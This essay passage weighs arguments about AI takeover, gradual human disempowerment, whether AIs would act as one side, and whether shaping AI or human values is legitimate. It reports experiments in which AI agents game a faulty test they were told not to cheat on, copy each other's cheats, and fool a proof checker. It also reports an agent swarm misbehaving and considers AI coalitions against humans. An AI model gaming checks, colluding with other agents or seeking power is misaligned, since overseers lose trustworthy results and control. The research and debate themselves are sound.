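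The chance of punishment could also fall without any revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people largely because they needed people. States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to provide schooling and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil, need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Even a dictator needs human police. They may refuse an order, and the dictator can't do too much harm to the population they come from. If AIs do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the police, these restraints weaken even if the constitution stays the same.

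Hanson counts on competition to make companies supply well-behaved AIs, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to make companies and governments give AIs more authority, because those that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that don't. Both effects could easily occur together. A firm might hand its purchasing to an AI because the AI is honest and good at it, and every such decision would still reduce the number of humans whose cooperation anyone needs.

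Hanson proposes that people insure themselves against losing their jobs to AI. His "robots-took-most-jobs insurance" would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land. This might keep humans comfortable for as long as property rights last. But the insurance relies on courts to enforce it, so it wouldn't help if courts stopped protecting humans. Kulveit and colleagues point out a related weakness in government payments, which is that citizens would come to depend on the state for income just as it stopped needing their taxes.

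Hanson writes in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that when cars replaced horses, people who loved working with horses could expect lower wages, but the horses did far worse, since most couldn't earn enough to survive. Humans have an advantage over horses because they own property and the law recognises it, but that advantage lasts only as long as the law protects it.

The history that Kulveit and colleagues rely on is mixed. Norway earns a great deal from oil and its government still answers to voters, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that produced them. But Norway had those institutions before it had the oil, and humans still run them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios also all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Questioning that assumption doesn't help Hanson much, since he too expects AIs to become very capable.

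### Would AIs act as one side?

Carlsmith's objection adds together the power of all the AIs. Barnett, the reader who compared AIs to smart people, disputed this in a comment under Carlsmith's essay on 10 January 2024. He argued that many takeover stories treat all the copies of a model, or even all AIs, as one agent. For instance, an AI whose job is to catch deception by other AIs has no strong reason to join the deceivers merely because it is an AI too.

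If he is right, humans might be safe even if AIs held most of the power. In another hypothetical example, nine rival groups of AIs each have 10 percent of the world's power and humans have the remaining 10 percent. If one group tried to rob humans and everyone else enforced the law, that group would face opponents with nine times its power.

The next day, a commenter called Nick K. replied that a divided group of AIs could be just as bad for humans. He wrote that Barnett was assuming many robustly aligned AIs. In the example, the other eight groups need some reason to defend humans. They might care about humans or want to uphold a rule that protects everyone. Otherwise, they may ask for a share instead. The European powers of the 1880s were rivals, and they still divided most of Africa among themselves.

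Experiments have begun to show whether AIs restrain each other or follow each other into misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

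Vaid then had an AI reviewer decide which work to accept. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. He also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

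Barnett's argument relies partly on plots being hard to keep secret, but Vaid's agents had no plot to expose. Their cheating spread openly because each agent could see what the others had done and often what the system had approved. AIs could in principle slide into other kinds of misconduct in the same way, without thinking of themselves as a side.

But honest agents also had a large effect. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. However, once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated despite warnings. Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

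These results concern conduct more than values. The same model, with the same training, was mostly honest in one setting and mostly dishonest in another. This fits Hanson's view that norms and incentives govern behaviour more than character does, but it is also a reason to worry about what happens when the norms go wrong. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with little at stake, so the results don't show that agents who copy a forbidden shortcut would also join in robbing or killing people.

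AIs have resisted each other's misconduct in a longer task as well. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to fool the automatic checker, and its fake proofs spread through a shared library. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 percent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, more than the share that cheated. They audited the fakes, warned their peers, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks. By contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the misbehavior of a swarm of OpenAI agents in 2026. The agents that found the swarm's message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they were a poor sample of AIs in general.

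The DeepMind whistleblowers are good evidence for Barnett's view that AIs won't automatically side with one another. But they failed to stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement. The peace Hanson envisions depends on someone having those means and being willing to use them on humans' behalf.

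## Would human descendants be any less alien, and may we control their values?

AIs may turn out to want very strange things, but Hanson thinks our biological descendants will too. If he is right, people who dread AIs for their values should dread their distant descendants just as much. Hardly anyone does, so he suspects that something other than values causes the dread.

### Change without AI

In "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear", a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, even if nobody builds an advanced AI. In the language of AI risk, they will be "unaligned". He assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, so the same kind of baby can grow up with very different customs and values; that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years; and that this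 pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, forty years would bring 2,000 years' worth of change, so some of us might live to meet these descendants.

Hanson compares this future with "foom", the scenario in which one AI improves itself so fast that it overpowers everyone else. He sees three main differences. Descendants in foom come from metal and mathematics rather than sex and parenting, though he doubts that this can matter so much. Foom also happens much faster, at a speed he finds implausible. Finally, a single conquering AI is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans.

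The first assumption has some expert support. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says his critics assume less plasticity than he does, but anthropologists, who study the matter most, tend to agree with him. The link between culture and the economy is harder to check. By his figures, the economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with every 1,000 years a few centuries ago, so growth is about 67 times as fast, but nobody has a unit for measuring whether values change that much faster too.

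It also matters why values change. If people mostly change their values because they hear better arguments, we might agree with our descendants once we had heard those arguments. In the Overcoming Bias summary of his 2023 conversations, Hanson writes that reason has had "only a modest influence" on them, and he expects this to continue. He mostly expects value drift, meaning change that doesn't come from reasoning people would endorse.

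Two of his guests disputed the history. The game designer Frank Lantz condensed their conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, and he warns that he edited and paraphrased them, so the wording is mostly his.

Katja Grace thought that instrumental values, which people hold as a means to something else, change a lot, while core values such as experiencing happiness have stayed much the same. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that humans don't know which of their values are core. For example, they don't know whether they want profits so that others will like them, or want others to like them so that they can make profits. Grace replied that she could still recognise a world that lacked what she cares about, such as one where nothing happened except that a number in a ledger grew.

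Hanson also asked how abstractly Grace would describe what she wanted to keep. Someone might not mind losing a song if hip hop survives, or losing hip hop if music survives, or even losing music if people still enjoy something complex and skilful. He knew of no principle for where to stop. This is a good question, but Hanson's claim that values have changed enormously depends on the level of description as much as Grace's claim that they haven't. Ancient Greek parents loved their children, yet some left unwanted newborns outdoors to die. The value has lasted if we describe it as love of children, but it has changed completely if we describe it as a rule about which babies to raise.

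Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of the present and find a lot of good in it beyond its medicine and houses. He thought most would, on reflection, endorse most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson said they might deplore that we have abandoned their gods, talk back to authority, and put romance ahead of devotion to family. Mowshowitz replied that most of the old customs had served prosperity and social order, and that people who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons would be fine with stopping once those reasons were gone. Hanson said that people don't think of their attitudes to marriage, war or death as practical arrangements.

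Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, though not very happy about it. His reaction is some evidence that human values have stayed within a range that other humans can tolerate. It is weaker evidence about a future in which, as Hanson notes, genetic engineering and other technologies could change minds in new ways.

Hanson also compared AIs to grandchildren. People might not mind if their grandchildren ignored their instructions and did something different with an inheritance, and he wants AIs to have the same freedom. Mowshowitz pointed out that there is a wide range between regretting what a grandchild did and wishing he had never been born. When Mowshowitz asked how bad things would have to get, Hanson said he would regret building AIs if he would have preferred humans to live on for a while and then go extinct.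 He also said that vast uniformity would disappoint him. So Hanson has a limit too, but he would tolerate much more than Mowshowitz would, and he doesn't expect AIs to reach that limit.

Hanson restated the comparison with human descendants in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (September 2025), published the same day as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. By his account, they argue that nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will want once it is far more powerful, just as nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Hanson replied that this argument proves too much. Selection and training will also shape human descendants, so the same reasoning implies that they would be joyless and would kill anyone weaker.

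The argument needs a premise that separates humans from AIs, and the obvious candidate is the human brain. Every generation so far has had nearly the same brain, with the same capacity for affection, boredom and grief, and this has constrained culture. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that human descendants can only create cultures that a mind with human emotions could create, and that digital minds have no such limit by default. According to another comment, it is sadly easy to convince a human that he is Jesus but very hard to convince him that he is the Golden Gate Bridge. (In 2024, Anthropic amplified one internal feature of a Claude model, and the model began describing itself as the bridge.) Hanson answered that the range of human values is already terrifying enough. That is true, but a limited range that includes some horrors could still be much safer than an unlimited one.

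### If drift is that bad

Carlsmith thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified the Greeks would be by us, even after reflection. But he finds this part of Hanson's case more interesting than the claim that AIs will resemble us, so he grants the history and supposes that, even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants were like paperclippers to us and built a world with no value by our standards. Hanson treats this as a reason to worry less about AIs. Carlsmith replies that anyone who cares whether the future has value should want more control, including over human values. If two dogs are equally likely to bite, whether to worry about both or neither depends on how likely that is.

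More control wouldn't have to fix today's opinions forever. Carlsmith wants to leave room for the kind of moral progress we would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith's reconstruction of the charge also includes two fears, that the future won't be good and that our successors will kill us, and drift has much less to do with the second. Hanson asks how sure we are that human descendants would be less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations. We can be fairly sure, because people have been raising children with unfamiliar values for a long time, and those children have very rarely killed off their parents' generation when they came to power. A reader of Hanson's 2023 post similarly complained that he hadn't highlighted "all humans die", which seemed to the reader an important difference between foom and ordinary change.

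### Asking the Greeks

Hanson also argues that if our ancestors had been able to see the future and stop it, we wouldn't be here, so surely we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them.

Carlsmith answers that this proves very little, because nearly any being is glad that the process that created it didn't produce beings with other values. If we accidentally filled the future with creatures that wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't controlled the future more, but we wouldn't take that as a sign that we had chosen well.

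Carlsmith proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make us more Greek. One traditional answer is yes. We could sit down with Aristotle, who thought some people were slaves by nature, and explain why he was wrong. If he came to agree, then preventing the abolition of slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. On this view, we should leave later generations free to change their values because they may reason their way to something better. But Hanson denies that reason has had much to do with how values have changed.

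The other answer is that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection. If we should still leave the future alone, as they did, we should accept a future that would horrify us even after we fully understood it. Carlsmith questions why that would be good.

Hanson could take a position between these two and argue that blind social forces drove most changes in values, but that the Greeks would approve of many of them anyway. For example, even if factory wages did more than any philosopher to free grown children from their fathers' authority, a Greek father might still come to think the change was good. But then the Greeks were lucky, and we have little reason to expect the same luck unless something makes those forces tend towards what people would endorse.

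Hanson's better argument for leaving values alone is that controlling them would take a great deal of power. In Lantz's retelling, he says places that forbid change lose out to places that allow it, so anyone who wants to hold values in place has to control the whole world. Humans have little experience of global government, and he thinks it has enormous perils. He also fears a civilisation that never leaves the solar system because it is afraid of what its colonists might become. Carlsmith's argument leaves out these dangers. A person could agree that value drift will be terrible and still think a world government with authority over values would be worse.

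Hanson also doubts, perhaps too confidently, that lasting control is possible. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that human-level AI would allow people to preserve whole minds and consult them about future choices, and that digital error correction would make copying mistakes extremely unlikely. If so, control is more feasible than Hanson thinks, but also more dangerous, because whoever got it first could make their own errors permanent, just as an ancient Athenian with this technology might have preserved slavery.

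### Sally and Bill

Hanson says the people most worried about AI want AIs "thoroughly brainwashed to love us". Carlsmith thinks this confuses changing a person with affecting which person comes to exist. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. If you divert it towards a different button, which creates Bill, who thinks morality consists of duties and rules, you haven't brainwashed or lobotomised Sally, because she never existed.

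Carlsmith makes a similar distinction later in the series, when responding to C. S. Lewis. Lewis argued that people who don't believe in objective moral truth must be tyrants if they try to shape the values of future people. Carlsmith mostly disagrees, partly because creating Bob instead of Alice is different from brainwashing Alice until she is like Bob.

Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that present AI training doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch, and that it raises much more serious concerns about brainwashing. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to behave as they want. If the model already has its own values when the further training starts, the developers are changing an existing mind, like Sally's, but if it has none until they finish, they are creating a new one, like Bill's. Nobody knows when, if ever, a model becomes someone whom training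 could wrong. The concern is more serious for a model that has been working for months and objects to the changes than for one that has just begun to form sentences.

The example also doesn't cover most of the ways people influence their descendants' values, because parents, schools and governments shape the values of children who already exist. We don't usually call this brainwashing, but we would if a school punished every doubt and kept its pupils from hearing any other view. Carlsmith shows that shaping future values isn't always brainwashing, but he doesn't establish how much of it would be.

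### Mistrusting everyone

Carlsmith remains uncomfortable about controlling future people's values, even though he has just argued that drift would call for it. He asks whether someone who diverts the boulder is "playing too much God, or too-Stalin". He calls this active, controlling attitude "yang" and contrasts it with "yin", which is receptive and lets things go. In *When "yang" goes wrong*, he recalls people who set out to fix a partner, plan an economy or design the perfect city, and learned that they should have left more alone. He also notes that in Yudkowsky's picture of the future, both the humans and the AIs want to control the universe, and the AIs are worse only because they have the wrong values. This is awkward because if we condemn the AIs for being grabby, we condemn ourselves too.

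In *An even deeper atheism*, the essay after his reply to Hanson, Carlsmith argues that the discomfort should grow. By "deep atheism" he means a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence as such, which he associates with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also thinks that value is "fragile", so that a future built around slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith suggests that the best argument for this concerns extreme optimisation. Two goals can agree in ordinary cases but diverge when someone pursues one of them very hard. A school that rewards high marks will usually teach its pupils something, but one that pursues only marks will drill them on past papers all day.

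This argument applies to humans too. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarians and religious believers agree about giving to charity. But if each group pursued its morality to the limit, Alexander says, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers would spend all their time singing songs of praise. Similarly, Yudkowsky counts as worthless a future in which people live in machines that give them pleasant experiences with no contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be fine with that future, and if their views survived reflection, they would effectively be paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky.

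Taken far enough, this attitude leads a person to trust nobody else with the future, or even himself after reading a moving book. Hanson accuses Yudkowsky of othering the AIs, and Carlsmith observes that this more extreme view "others" everyone. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky holds it. Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans with complete power would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But nobody has shown that human values would converge on reflection, so anyone who trusts humans and not AIs because they expect this convergence needs to argue for it.

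Carlsmith concludes that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power. Humans have never all shared one set of values, and they get along partly because nobody has the power to rearrange the universe alone. This brings him closer to Hanson, but he doesn't think that having many competing AIs is enough, because humans could still die unless agents who care about good things hold some of the power.

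One reader replied that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, and it doesn't seem to be. This is a fair objection to treating different values as a threat in themselves. But babies are born weak and spend years learning from the people already here, and none grows up to be thousands of times more capable than everyone else. The reader acknowledged that things could go very badly if AIs were warlike, stood apart from human culture or formed a coalition against us.

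### Drift and selection

Hanson has since come to see one kind of cultural change as a disaster. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines his talk at the 2024 Manifest conference. He argued that cultures stay adaptive more through competition with each other than through change within each one, and that there are now far fewer separate cultures. In the past, a people with ruinous customs might starve or lose a war to neighbours with better ones. Now that there is less famine and war, bad customs can spread for a long time before anyone suffers from them.

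Falling fertility is the symptom that worries him most. In "Don't Enslave Digital Minds", a later post on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that world population will start to fall in a few decades and that innovation will then stop for a long time. He expects small, insular, fertile groups such as the Amish to replace the present world culture in a few centuries. The Amish, who number roughly 400,000 in North America, have long doubled their population about every twenty years. At that rate they would pass eight billion in a little under 300 years, provided their children kept staying in the community and having large families.

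If people develop digital minds before innovation stops, Hanson thinks they are the most likely solution. These minds include human-level AIs and "ems", or computer emulations of human brains. Firms could copy them quickly and cheaply, so a competitive economy would select strongly among their cultures. He therefore wants digital minds to be free to evolve their own cultures, as each human generation is when it grows up. Some people want to keep digital minds servile and stop their cultures from departing from ours, which he says "looks a lot like slavery".

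So he deplores drift in humans and welcomes rapid cultural change in AIs. This isn't quite a contradiction, because he objects only to change without selection. In the Overcoming Bias post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he explains that once digital minds earn only enough to keep running, poverty, disease and war could again eliminate bad customs. He sees no reason to expect less drift within their cultures, but he expects selection to correct it. Strict human control would prevent that selection and leave both humans and AIs drifting, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety. He would accept AIs' values changing in roughly the same ways, and by roughly as much, as human values would have changed without AIs, even if the changes happened much sooner.

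But an adaptive culture is one that survives and spreads, which doesn't make it good for the people it displaces. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why humans would want AI cultures to be more adaptive when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. Another, commenting on *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, asked whether AIs that had learned kindness from us would still be kind after ten generations of brutal selection. Hanson has pointed out that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers. A commenter replied that until recently, foragers mostly survived in places that farmers couldn't easily reach or didn't want. This is a serious problem for Hanson, because the stronger the selection he hopes for, the less reason we have to expect AIs to keep any kindness that puts them at a disadvantage.

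Hanson's newer forecast also undermines his older argument. In 2023 he said that even without AI, change would speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He now expects that without digital minds, innovation will continue at about its old pace for several more decades and then stop for centuries. Human values might still drift a long way in that time. But if the great acceleration depends on AI, humans without AI are no longer on course to become as strange as quickly.

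Hanson asked one commenter why anyone comfortable with human descendants having different values should be pickier about digital minds. But he himself isn't comfortable with where human descendants are heading. In *Directed Culture Trials* (October 2026), he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. In *The End Of Culture*, on Overcoming Bias, he says the most promising remedies for cultural drift all replace accidental variation and selection with "deliberate steering".

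Steering a culture towards survival is looser control than dictating what an AI must love, and Hanson could say that it leaves people free in everything else. But people care a great deal about the values he most wants to change, such as how many children to have. Their grandchildren would inherit the results without having agreed to them, and that lack of consent is a large part of why he objects when others propose to shape AIs' values in advance.
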